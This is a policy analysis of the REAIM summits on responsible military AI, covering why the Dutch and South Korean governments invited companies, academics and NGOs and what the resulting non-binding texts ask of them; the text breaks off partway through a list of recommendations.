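# Why the Netherlands and South Korea built REAIM as a multistakeholder summit on military AI

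## What is REAIM, and which state-only forums already dealt with military AI?

REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is a series of international summits on how armed forces develop and use artificial intelligence. The Netherlands started the series in The Hague in February 2023, with South Korea as co-host, and summits in Seoul and A Coruña, Spain, followed. Governments, companies, universities, think tanks and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) attend. The summits have produced texts that governments may endorse but that create no legal duties.

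By 2023, diplomats had spent almost a decade discussing autonomous weapons, one part of the subject, in Geneva under a weapons treaty. The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee was a second venue. The United States created a third at the Hague summit by launching a declaration for governments to join. The Dutch and South Korean choice of a wider format is easiest to understand by comparison with these three forums, where only states negotiate.

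### What military AI covers

Public argument about AI in war mostly concerns lethal autonomous weapon systems, which can find and attack targets with little or no human involvement, but armed forces also use AI for much else. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a policy note from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, lists autonomy in drones and cyber operations alongside several less visible uses. AI helps commanders analyse a battlefield quickly, sifts large volumes of intelligence and surveillance data for threats, plans supply chains, predicts when equipment will need maintenance and generates simulated environments for training. The scope of military AI is also uncertain, because some countries give their armed forces policing, border control and disaster relief duties while others confine them to the battlefield.

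Israel's use of targeting software in Gaza shows why the distinction between weapons and other uses of military AI matters. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes an exchange about it at a treaty meeting in Geneva. The Palestinian delegation blamed the high number of civilian deaths on the widespread use of systems such as Lavender, which helps select targets. Israel answered that it used no AI system that autonomously chose or attacked targets, and that people identified the targets. If Israel's account is right, this type of software is decision support, not an autonomous weapon. Rules written only for autonomous weapons would then not cover it, even if it strongly influenced who was killed.

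Some of the dangers Persi Paoli and colleagues describe can also arise without autonomous weapons. Faster decisions leave less time to catch a miscalculation before a crisis escalates. Biased or poor data can mislead the officer who relies on it, and suspected violations of the laws of war are harder to investigate when nobody can understand how a system works.

### The summits from The Hague to Nairobi

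Wopke Hoekstra, then the Dutch foreign minister, announced the first REAIM summit at the UN General Assembly in September 2022. The Dutch foreign and defence ministries were to host it jointly at the World Forum in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands to host international summit on artificial intelligence*. South Korea co-hosted. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, published in March 2023, put attendance at about 2,000 people from government, industry, academia and civil society.

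South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, together with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom. Spain hosted the third in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, having originally planned it for September 2025. The summits produced the Call to Action (The Hague), the Blueprint for Action (Seoul) and the Pathways to Action (A Coruña).

Some observers expected the A Coruña summit to be the last. But in June 2026 Kenya announced in Geneva that it would host a fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027, the first in Africa. *Kenya to host global military AI summit in 2027* (Etyang, 2026) reported that Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, wanted the Nairobi summit to move from discussing policy to putting responsible AI into practice.

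The series has no founding treaty or fixed membership, so the organisers decide whom to invite. They left out Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, a mid-2026 overview of the competing forums, describes the summits as open to every other state, though not every state has attended.

### The CCW expert group

The longest-running talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that bans or restricts particular types of weapon through separate protocols. Its parties held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016. They then created a formal Group of Governmental Experts, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, none of them legally binding.

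The Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW's *Final report* (2025) reproduces the group's most recent completed mandate, which dates from November 2023. The parties asked the group to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" on emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems. The group was to do this without prejudging the nature of the instrument, which left room for a treaty protocol or something weaker. It had ten days of meetings a year and was to report to the treaty's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. The mandate did not cover intelligence analysis, logistics or most decision support.

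Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group during this period, so the Netherlands was leading the state-only talks on autonomous weapons while it promoted REAIM for military AI more broadly. That makes it hard to see the summits as a Dutch withdrawal from the Geneva talks. A United Nations transcript records the chair presenting the group's final report, which the group adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026.

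Critics of the CCW complain most about its consensus rule. Many multilateral bodies can settle disputes by majority vote, at least on procedure. The CCW cannot, so any one party can block a decision, including the adoption of an agenda. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argues that consensus has turned over time from an aspiration into "a requirement without which action is impossible" (quoted in Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*).

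NGOs can attend the expert group, and the treaty's rules of procedure let observers at CCW meetings submit papers and make statements. This access is now regularly challenged. At the annual meeting of November 2023, Russia objected to the participation of observers and argued that they should speak only in informal mode (Varella and Acheson, 2023, *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes*). A year later, it wanted each NGO to speak only once, after states had finished their discussion, and "only in a nonpoliticized manner". Austria, Germany, Japan, the United States and others refused. The parties could not confirm their rules of procedure and met informally for the whole session.

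The dispute returned just before the Review Conference. In November 2026, two annual CCW meetings on mines and explosive remnants of war ended without an agenda because Russia again demanded limits on observers. Russia objected mainly to the European Union, which had used its speaking time as an observer to condemn the war against Ukraine, but the limits would have applied to NGOs too. Russia also wanted an assurance that the whole observer segment would stop if any party complained of a breach. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say.

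The main question at the Review Conference, which opened on 16 November 2026, was whether to start negotiating binding rules, as Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. The talks ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November, past their Friday deadline.

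Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed during that last night. On Friday afternoon, delegates in a closed meeting were considering a proposal to negotiate a "framework protocol". By about two in the morning, this had shrunk to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the prohibitions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had gone. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and interprets motives from that position. The outcome is not in dispute, though, and ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, also describes two more years of talks to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment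 to binding rules.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but granted that the glass could look half empty. The talks have survived, and their aim is now an instrument rather than only a set of elements for one. But states must still work it out by consensus, so those that opposed binding rules in November can still block them in 2028.

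### The First Committee and the Political Declaration

The General Assembly's First Committee deals with disarmament and international security. It meets for about five weeks each year from early October and sends its resolutions to the full Assembly for endorsement (Global Partners Digital, 2020). Anyone with a valid UN grounds pass can attend.

In the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, every UN member has one vote and a simple majority is enough, so a single government cannot block a text as it can in the CCW. In October 2025 the United States and Russia both voted against a resolution on military AI sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea, but the Assembly adopted it that December. General Assembly resolutions on such matters are only recommendations, however, so leading military powers that lose a vote can carry on as before. The difference in voting rules helps explain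 why, as Just Security notes, many major military states want the talks on autonomous weapons to stay in the CCW. The First Committee has no authority over the CCW group, although it can start a separate process of its own.

Bonnie Jenkins, then the US under secretary for arms control, launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the Hague summit in February 2023. Only states can join, and they make a political, non-treaty commitment to a list of practices, twelve in the original version. These include legal reviews of military AI, safeguards in the systems, appropriate human judgement over their use, and senior officials' oversight of high-consequence applications such as weapons. The declaration attracted considerable support among like-minded governments, and the participating states held a first plenary meeting in March 2024,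 but the United States has since suspended its work on the declaration.

Like REAIM, the declaration covers military AI in general, and the First Committee can also take up the whole field. The two host governments could therefore have discussed more than autonomous weapons in a state-only forum. They needed a reason other than the breadth of the subject to invite firms, academics and NGOs to The Hague.

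### Who speaks and who decides

Calling REAIM "multistakeholder" means that companies, academics, think tanks and NGOs take part in the summit alongside governments, not that they vote on the result. In a "state-only" forum, only states negotiate and decide, even if others attend and speak. The CCW expert group is state-only in this sense, although NGOs follow its sessions.

The Hague summit included a state-only meeting. According to Just Security, different institutions ran about 25 public panels over two days, and representatives of 80 states, many of them ministers, held a closed roundtable on the second day. The Dutch foreign minister announced the Call to Action at the end of the summit. Only governments count as endorsers of the Call to Action and the later outcome documents.

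REAIM and the CCW differ less in who decides than in who speaks, who sets the programme and whose expertise enters the discussion. The difference in who speaks is one of degree, since NGOs also address CCW meetings when Russia's objections do not prevent it. The difference in who sets the programme is larger. Observers at the CCW respond to an agenda that the parties have adopted, while outside institutions in The Hague organised sessions on subjects such as drone swarms, nuclear risk and harm to civilians. Under its 2023 mandate, the CCW group was to bring in legal, military and technological expertise, so the CCW is not closed to it.

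The gap may be widest for industry. The participant list of the CCW parties' meeting in November 2025 includes seven academic and non-governmental organisations, among them Stop Killer Robots, Article 36 and the University of Geneva, but no companies. This is weak evidence about the expert group's longer sessions, because the meeting lasted one day and dealt with procedure, so few firms would have had reason to attend. Companies build much of the technology, and REAIM's organisers invited them from the start. Before the Seoul summit, *Putting the Second REAIM Summit into Context*, from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, identified REAIM as the only multistakeholder forum among the diplomatic initiatives on military AI.

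## What reasons did the Dutch and Korean governments give for including firms, academics and NGOs?

By October 2021, sixteen months before the summit in The Hague, the Dutch government had decided to invite companies, academics and NGOs. Its main argument was that the civilian sector develops most AI, so governments should not discuss the military uses only among themselves. In the Dutch government's letters to parliament about the summit, South Korea first appears in January 2023, when it had already agreed to co-host. South Korean ministers supported the open format but gave fewer reasons for it.

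### From a treaty to a conference

The summit grew out of a motion in the Dutch parliament about weapons of mass destruction. On 24 April 2019 Sven Koopmans, an MP for the liberal VVD, and seven colleagues warned that new technology was making it cheaper and easier to build weapons that could kill on an unprecedented scale. Existing non-proliferation treaties did not cover these weapons. *Motie van het lid Koopmans c.s* (Koopmans, Van Helvert and colleagues, 2019) called on the government to push with like-minded countries for a treaty or other binding rules on their production, deployment, spread and use. The motion does not mention AI, companies or NGOs.

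The Dutch government did not want a general treaty. Stef Blok, then foreign minister, explained why in a September 2019 letter to the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, 2019). He argued that existing international law was sufficient for the time being, that new technologies were too varied for one treaty, and that extra rules could hold back useful civilian applications. He preferred agreements on particular technologies, and he planned a conference where partner countries, companies, experts and NGOs would discuss standards for the commercial drone industry. The government's answer to Koopmans therefore already included a conference with these groups before AI became the main subject.

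Dutch diplomats had brought together a similar mix of participants before. In the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2019) of 13 May, an earlier letter with the same title, Blok cited the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, which the Netherlands had initiated in 2016 so that governments, companies, civil society and academics could discuss norms for responsible behaviour online.

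In October 2020, Blok still considered existing law sufficient (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, 2020), but he arranged for legal experts to look for gaps in it. At a meeting that November, co-organised by the Asser Institute, the experts concluded that the law applied in full and was sufficient for now, though governments might have to reinterpret it later.

The following March, Koopmans asked what had become of his motion. *Vragen van het lid Koopmans (VVD) aan de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Koopmans and Blok, 2021) includes a plan for an international conference on the responsible use of new technologies, with drone swarms and robotics as possible subjects. Blok said that these technologies often come from the civilian market and have both civilian and military uses, which makes them easy to obtain and hard for governments to control. In the same answer,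 he said it was important to cooperate with companies and knowledge institutes as well as NATO and UN partners. He did not explicitly connect the two points, but together they suggest that an agreement among states alone might fall short because governments would be making rules for technology they neither develop nor fully control.

### The Dutch letters of 2021 to 2023

On 11 October 2021, Ben Knapen, by then foreign minister, announced a conference on military AI planned for late 2022, in the *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Tweede Kamer, 2021). He wrote that the government wanted to keep the country's technological lead and use AI for its security, that new technology came largely from the civilian sector, and that the Netherlands and its companies needed a level playing field with other countries. He concluded that states should make agreements with other relevant actors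 as well as with each other. Politicians, knowledge institutes, civil society organisations and businesses would be involved in both the preparations and the conference.

Knapen did not explain what an agreement with the firms would add to one between governments. A level playing field means that foreign competitors face the same rules as Dutch companies, and governments could agree on those rules among themselves and then regulate their own firms. His argument also gives a reason to talk to companies and research institutes, which develop the technology, but hardly one to talk to NGOs. He did write that broader support would make agreements more effective, but he meant support from more countries and used the point to justify looking beyond the usual like-minded group.

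Foreign minister Wopke Hoekstra and defence minister Kajsa Ollongren reported on the preparations on 8 July 2022 in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2022). They started from the same premise about the civilian sector as Blok, who three years earlier had used the worry about innovation to argue against a treaty, but they used it to argue for hearing the people who do the research. Because it was important to keep room for research and innovation, they wrote, the conference would give all relevant stakeholders a platform to share knowledge and experience and to propose what a joint agenda on responsible use should contain.

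The two ministers also gave the conference a scope that suited a wide group of participants. They wanted to discuss the whole life cycle of AI, from research and education through development to its adoption by armed forces, not only its use in combat. Officials had already consulted companies, academics, think tanks and NGOs on the conference's aims and intended results, but they had begun closer talks with a group of 17 countries on the possible political outcome.

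The third letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2023), followed on 26 January 2023, three weeks before the summit. In it, Hoekstra and Ollongren called it very important for countries to hold the conversation with the other main players in the "AI chain" as well as with each other. They repeated that AI develops mostly in the civilian sector and offered little other argument. But the format clearly mattered to the officials who prepared the letter. In an internal memo of 12 January, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023) advised the minister to approve a text that would again draw attention to the summit's multistakeholder character. The same memo presented the summit as the government's way of carrying out the Koopmans motion, although the ministers were now seeking an international declaration on AI and had no treaty in prospect.

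Over these fifteen months, the Dutch government envisioned a shrinking role for non-state participants. Knapen wanted agreements with them. In July 2022 the government expected them to share knowledge and make proposals, and in January 2023 it expected them to take part in a conversation. Hoekstra and Ollongren still hoped for follow-up projects that every stakeholder could join. But when the summit ended, the Government of the Netherlands (2023) described the Call to Action as a text that government representatives had agreed on.

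The January letter is also the first of the three to name South Korea, which the Dutch had approached and found willing to co-host. Hoekstra and Ollongren did not list the 17 countries consulted in 2022, so South Korea may have been among them. But Knapen had announced a conference with companies and NGOs nine months before that consultation was mentioned, so the Dutch seem to have originally chosen the format.

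### What MPs asked for in October 2022

On 5 October 2022, a parliamentary committee discussed autonomous weapons and the coming conference with Hoekstra and Ollongren. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2022) records a debate about treaties and allies. Jasper van Dijk of the Socialist Party, who also spoke for Labour, wanted autonomous weapons on the agenda and hoped work on a treaty would begin at the conference. He feared Russia would block one in the CCW. Salima Belhaj of the progressive liberal party D66 wanted the Netherlands to start a parallel process with willing countries and thought the conference was the obvious moment for it. She pointed out that companies themselves had been asking for regulation for years.

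The Christian Democrat Derk Boswijk did not oppose the conference but wanted the Netherlands to take any definitive step together with NATO. He warned that the country might otherwise end up enthusiastic about an outcome its allies had no use for. Peter Valstar of the VVD was wary of rules that opponents would not verifiably obey. None of the four asked why companies or NGOs should attend.

Hoekstra told the committee that the conference would not come anywhere near solving the problem and that the government would pursue rules on autonomous weapons through the CCW and the UN. He and Ollongren had already written in July that they did not intend to reach decisions on such weapons outside the CCW. This modest aim may have made a format open to firms, academics and NGOs easier to accept, since the negotiations on autonomous weapons stayed in Geneva.

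Hoekstra also made his most specific argument for outside expertise during the debate. The government wanted to ban weapons that operate without any human judgement, but specialists disagreed about whether a person has to exercise that judgement early in the process, just before an attack, or both. Hoekstra said that ministers needed to discuss this with more experts, "ethicists and others", because so much remained unknown. He was talking about autonomous weapons in general, not defending the summit's guest list.

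### South Korea's reasons

In its early statements, South Korea encouraged an open format but said little about why. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Co-hosting the REAIM 2023 Summit*, South Korea wanted to create political momentum for more dialogue among governments, international organisations, companies, civil society and academia, and would draw on its experience of organising the 2013 Seoul Conference on Cyberspace. Like the Netherlands, South Korea had already worked with other stakeholders on digital security, and this familiarity may partly explain why the format appealed to both.

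At the end of the Hague summit, South Korean foreign minister Park Jin promised to prioritize dialogue among governments, the private sector, civil society and academia. In *Closing Remarks by H.E. Park Jin*, Park (2023) said that AI is harder to control than military hardware because it consists mainly of invisible software. He added that AI is so important to civilian economies that countries that are behind will resist controls that stop them from catching up. Both points suggest that governments would benefit from hearing from the companies and researchers who know the technology, but Park did not draw that conclusion. He moved on to South Korea's own reasons for taking up the subject.

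Cho Tae-yul, Park's successor, made the clearest South Korean argument at the Seoul summit on 9 September 2024. In *Opening Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul* (Cho, 2024), he said that AI was advancing rapidly and therefore needed "agile governance", which "cannot be the work of states alone" and required an inclusive multistakeholder approach. He called the mix of expertise and insights REAIM's unique strength.

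Cho's premise about speed is easy to accept, but it is less obvious that more participants make governance faster, since consulting dozens of organisations also takes time. One could answer that developers notice new capabilities and failures before diplomats do, so including them keeps a discussion up to date. Cho did not make this argument. In his closing speech the next day, he simply stated that the "collective wisdom from all stakeholders" would be the key to success (Cho (2024), in *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul*).

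At the opening, South Korea's defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, focused on the risks and benefits of military AI. The Ministry of National Defense's *The military application of AI is a double-edged sword... requiring global cooperation* (2024) quotes his call for a balanced approach and global cooperation. Asia Business Daily's *Military Use of AI is a Double-Edged Sword"… Opening of REAIM Conference* (2024) adds his demand for thorough standards and norms. Governments could pursue all of these aims among themselves, and Kim does not explain in either report why companies or NGOs should help.

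The ministries' English-language statements follow the same pattern. In February 2024, South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs defined the summit in *REAIM Regional Consultations (ASIA) Held on February 26-27* (2024) as a platform that promotes discussion of governance "through multi-stakeholder dialogue". That preparatory meeting in Singapore was mainly official. Foreign and defence officials from 12 countries joined the three hosts, although a research school and a mediation organisation helped to run it and experts from the UN and think tanks took part. In June, South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) listed industry, academia and civil society as participants without giving a reason. The two ministries described REAIM to the Korean press as a "1.5-track" forum, the diplomatic term for a meeting that is half official and half private, but this label does not justify the format.

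The South Korean government said much more about why it wanted to host. Park mentioned the threat from North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes, South Korea's position as a leading Asian developer of AI, and President Yoon Suk-yeol's wish to shape a "digital order" based on freedom, solidarity and human rights. Cho linked the 2024 summit to the country's ambition to be a "Global Pivotal State", the Yoon government's term for a South Korea with more influence in the world. Lee Won Ik, the ambassador in charge of preparations, said that hosting REAIM and the AI Seoul Summit in the same year showed that the country was playing a pivotal role in setting international norms for AI.

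In Netherlands and You's *Towards responsible AI in military domain* (2024), the Dutch embassy in Seoul also listed South Korea's practical qualifications. The country makes the memory chips that AI depends on, has its own generative models and produces advanced defence equipment. These strengths explain why South Korea would host a summit on military AI, but not why the summit would include firms, academics and NGOs, since a meeting of ministers alone could have served the same ambitions.

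### Which reasons the governments argued for

The two governments gave four kinds of reasons for including firms, academics and NGOs: outsiders had expertise, firms would have a role in carrying out any rules, including these groups would make the result more legitimate, and doing so served the national interest. They asserted some of these reasons without arguing for them.

Hoekstra gave expertise as a reason for broad participation. In *Speech Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the opening of the REAIM Summit*, Hoekstra (2023) told the military experts, academics, civil society representatives and officials in the hall that their knowledge was "very much needed", but did not list companies among them. A day later, in *Speech by Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event*, Hoekstra (2023) admitted that of everyone present "we politicians know the least about AI", and that this made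 him uncomfortable. He had already said so at the ministers' closed roundtable.

The admission was partly a courtesy to the audience, but it matches what he had told MPs four months earlier, and it is a real reason to seek advice. But governments can also get advice by putting specialists in their own delegations. Blok had told parliament in 2019 that the Netherlands sent a broad team of experts to the CCW talks. Neither Hoekstra nor Cho explained why that was not enough.

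The Dutch argued in several documents that rules have to reach the companies that build the technology, an argument South Korea's ministers hardly used. It starts from Blok's remarks of 2021 that governments struggle to control products from the civilian market. In the October 2022 debate, Ollongren added that human control has to be a requirement during research and development, before the armed forces buy a system, and that international agreements would give industry clear limits. If she is right, a text that developers ignore will come too late to influence the design of many systems. One question for the conference, according to the July 2022 letter, was how industry, knowledge institutes and civil society could strengthen the existing rules with concrete measures. In a note for the EU's foreign ministers, the Council of the European Union's *Presentation of the first Global Summit on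 Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Dutch delegation listed mobilising "a wide group of stakeholders" for next steps as one of the summit's three aims. The Dutch did not specify which commitments companies should make or who would check them.

Both governments treated the legitimacy of including firms, academics and NGOs as self-evident. Hoekstra said in his closing speech that AI "is all of our business" and as public as it is commercial. The Dutch embassy in Seoul called military AI a "multistakeholder phenomenon", which assumes that these groups should be included without explaining why. In *The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024 Opening Session* (2024), South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs praised the summit as the most comprehensive and inclusive platform on the subject, and Cho said that the Blueprint for Action represented the combined wisdom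 of governments, academia, industry and civil society.

The lack of an argument here matters most for NGOs. The point about the civilian sector does not cover them because they do not build AI, and only some of them have technical knowledge that governments lack. Neither government argued in these letters and speeches that NGOs should be invited because they can speak up for the civilians who suffer when military AI fails, though that would be an obvious reason to include them.

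The Dutch government openly cited the national interest. Knapen's reasoning in 2021 centred on a level playing field for Dutch companies. In July 2022, Hoekstra and Ollongren wrote that the conference would also help carry out the defence ministry's plans, which included working more closely with companies and knowledge institutes to support a technologically advanced army. Inviting industry to The Hague directly served that cooperation.

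The evidence for South Korea is more circumstantial. Korean companies held an exhibition and demonstrations in the lobby of the summit hotel in Seoul. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), they used the opportunity to learn about responsible AI and "to promote their products and technologies" to visitors from around the world. South Korean industry benefited from the open summit, but the ministry reported this as a result and never gave it as a reason for the format, so it is unclear whether Seoul wanted an open summit for that purpose.

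## What did the non-state participants do, and who endorsed the results?

Companies, academics and NGOs supplied much of the programme at the REAIM summits and advised on the Call to Action, but governments agreed the final texts. The published counts of endorsers include no company or NGO. About 60 governments endorsed the 2023 and 2024 documents, but only 45 have endorsed the 2026 one. China endorsed only the first document, and the United States endorsed the first two.

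### What happened at the summits

On 23 June 2023, Hoekstra and Ollongren reported to the Dutch parliament on the Hague summit (Tweede Kamer, *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie*, 2023). About 2,000 participants came from more than 100 countries, and 80 governments sent delegations. Outside organisations ran most of the more than 45 break-out sessions, which covered subjects such as gender bias in AI, cyber defence, space, and nuclear command and control. Just Security's figure of about 25 panels seems to cover only part of this programme.

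Universities and companies also had their own parts of the summit. Delft University of Technology and several foreign universities held an academic forum, where they argued that regulators should pay attention to how developers design a system, well before an army uses it. Their call for papers led to a collection of articles in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* in March 2023. In a "Responsible Innovation Hub", companies and research institutes demonstrated military uses of AI and explained how they tried to innovate responsibly. The Government of the Netherlands also described the hub as a place for companies to showcase their products. HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, had promised visitors "a large number of industry pitches and demonstrations".

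The sessions Just Security covered dealt most often with how people and machines should work together and how much control people should keep. Speakers had largely moved on from definitions to technical questions. The Red Cross and Amnesty International presented their positions on autonomous weapons. Some firms engaged with the ethical problems, and Europe's Future Combat Air System, a project to build a new generation of fighter aircraft, had set up an expert commission on responsible technology that included civil society. Other firms seemed to produce and sell their products without much transparency or concern. The computer scientist Stuart Russell questioned whether "responsible AI" could prevent unethical military uses at all.

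The open sessions gave both critics and suppliers a platform. But most of the organisers and prominent speakers came from Western countries, so the debate in The Hague was less global than one might assume from the attendance figures.

The Seoul summit was almost the same size. It drew 1,952 participants from 96 countries, 38 of them at ministerial level, according to Daum News' *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). Cho thanked 62 organisations for contributing to 47 break-out sessions, and more than 90 states joined the ministers' roundtable. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also held two special sessions. In one, experts from companies and universities explained what policymakers should understand about AI. In the other, engineers discussed how to put policies on responsible use into practice.

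Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024) describes a break-out session that the council, an American ethics institute, organised with an Oxford research institute. Kenneth Payne of King's College London said that it is easy to agree on norms that express concern but hard to get much further. Paul Lyons, a former US Navy captain at an American think tank, warned that there was also a race to innovate and that whoever moved first would set the values. In another break-out, Chinese representatives privately expressed concern about Israel's use of AI in Gaza. Their government did not endorse the summit's text, so such conversations may have been the summit's main source of information about China's views.

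At the company exhibition in Seoul, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai presented its unmanned vessels, and one of its officials told The Korea Times (2024) that the company was pleased to introduce them to "high-ranking foreign and defense ministry officials". Korea Aerospace Industries and the state's Agency for Defense Development showed unmanned air and land combat systems. Alexi Drew, a technology adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, said that while delegates accepted slow progress on rules as inevitable, companies just outside the doors were "actively selling the very systems" in question. SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) later examined how such firms might gain undue influence over policy.

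Research institutes also contributed to the programme in A Coruña. A researcher from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) spoke on a panel about agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision.

### How governments drafted the texts

Non-state participants did not have an equal say with governments, although a promotional film on the Government of the Netherlands' *About REAIM 2023* page promised that governments, businesses, academics and civil society organisations "will decide" what actions to take. According to the ministers' June 2023 letter in the Tweede Kamer, the Call to Action came out of about 18 months of consultations with a group of countries from every region, and also reflected conversations with companies, academics and civil society. Just Security describes regional consultations among states and exchanges with industry,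 followed by a workshop for experts from several disciplines.

Firms, academics and NGOs had a chance to influence the Call to Action before government representatives agreed on it. It is difficult to tell how much of the text these groups changed, because the ministers did not identify any passage that came from them.

For the Seoul summit, the hosts held another round of regional consultations, including meetings in Singapore, Türkiye and Chile, according to a South Korean press release on Publicnow (2024). Mainly officials attended the Singapore meeting, which gives little support to Cho's claim that the resulting Blueprint combined the wisdom of all the groups involved.

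### What the Call to Action asks of companies, academics and NGOs

Paragraph 17 of REAIM's Call to Action contains its main reason for a multistakeholder approach, which Dutch ministers had also given parliament. The endorsers acknowledge that introducing AI into the military is "a multi-stakeholder challenge" because AI develops primarily in the civil domain. They commit to continuing the multistakeholder dialogue and call on all stakeholders to contribute to international security.

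Paragraph 15 adds a reason for multistakeholder exchange that the Dutch letters had not developed. Countries differ in how they adopt military AI, and the endorsers argue that all states, "especially developing countries", need an international and multistakeholder exchange to benefit from the technology and deal with its risks. This argument for spreading knowledge would support inviting any group that has useful knowledge, whether or not it builds AI.

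The endorsers draw only light duties from these reasons. In paragraph 9, they stress that states, the private sector, civil society and academia need to collaborate and exchange information. In paragraph 16, they invite the non-state groups to contribute to discussions "at the multilateral level", which could include the UN as well as REAIM.

Paragraph 23 is the only one addressed to companies alone. It has two parts:

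- Companies should support and promote the responsible use of AI in the military domain.
- They should share good practices and policies with other stakeholders, bearing in mind national security and restrictions on proprietary commercial information.

The second request is more concrete, but its exceptions are broad. A company that sells a targeting system could plausibly withhold its test results under either exception. The endorsers do not ask companies to test products to a particular standard, report failures or refuse any type of customer, and they provide no way to check whether a company has shared anything. If the organizers invited industry to reach the people who build the technology, the Call to Action does little more than start a discussion with them.

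The endorsers make more specific requests of academics and think tanks, asking them to study the effects of adopting AI quickly, especially on cooperation between people and machines, and to propose practical solutions. Civil society appears in several lists of participants but has no paragraph of its own, so the role of NGOs is as vague as in the ministers' letters and speeches.

In paragraph 25, the endorsers invite "all stakeholders worldwide" to join, so a company or NGO could have joined on the same wording as a government. Some campaigners objected to the substance. Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, called the commitments weak and said the initiatives on responsible AI lacked political vision.

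### What the Blueprint changed

The Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024) is addressed to the same wide group but separates the roles more clearly. Its closing lines invite states to "join" it, while industry, academia, civil society and international organisations may "support and associate with" it. The difference has no legal effect, since the text binds nobody, but it does show that governments now saw themselves as the members of the initiative and everyone else as supporters.

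Clause 11 follows the same division. It encourages legal reviews of military AI, measures to build trust and reduce risk, and exchanges of lessons "among states". Other stakeholders may take part in these efforts "as appropriate", for example by circulating case studies. Clause 20 commits the endorsers to an open and inclusive dialogue with stakeholders, again "as appropriate". Clause 14 also calls for open and inclusive discussion, but on the grounds that states and regions have different security concerns and are at different stages of adopting AI, which is a reason to include more countries. The document no longer includes the Call to Action's argument about the civil sector.

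The Blueprint goes further in substance than its predecessor. Clause 9 lists principles for responsible use: humans remain accountable and can never transfer responsibility to machines, safeguards should reduce malfunctions and bias, and relevant personnel should be able to understand and trace what a system produces. Clause 4 names applications that may deserve particular attention, including AI-enabled weapons, decision support in combat and information operations. Clause 5 adds language on weapons of mass destruction, stressing the need to keep AI from contributing to their spread and to maintain human control over all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons.

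Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans described the change as a move from shared understanding "towards action" (Lee, 2024, *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*). Carnegie Council thought the principles were the lowest common denominator. Both descriptions are fair, because the nuclear clause is a real addition but most of the others either restate duties governments already accept or let governments decide the details. Clause 12 also reassures governments that responsible AI need not hamper research and innovation.

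### The Global Commission and the Pathways to Action

The Dutch government gave outsiders their most independent role in the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which it announced at the Hague summit. In their June 2023 letter, the Dutch ministers said they planned a commission of prominent people from politics, policy, academia, business and civil society, supported by academic experts.

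GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), the commission's main report, lists 18 commissioners, chaired by former South Korean foreign minister Yun Byung-se, and an advisory group of 31 experts. Most of the commissioners are academics. They include Russell, the sceptic from The Hague, as well as Payne and the Chinese AI researcher Yi Zeng. Business is less visible. The report's acknowledgements for comments include several ministries, the Red Cross, an AI policy NGO and the NATO Innovation Fund, but no AI developer or arms manufacturer.

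The commission met in five regions of the world from July 2024 and published its report in September 2025. Its central idea is "responsibility by design", which means that developers and armed forces should build legal and ethical requirements into a system from the earliest stage. The commissioners made five core recommendations:

1. Base the development and use of military AI on ethical principles and international law.
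2. Agree, at a legally binding level, that humans keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.
3. Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life, with rigorous training and testing.
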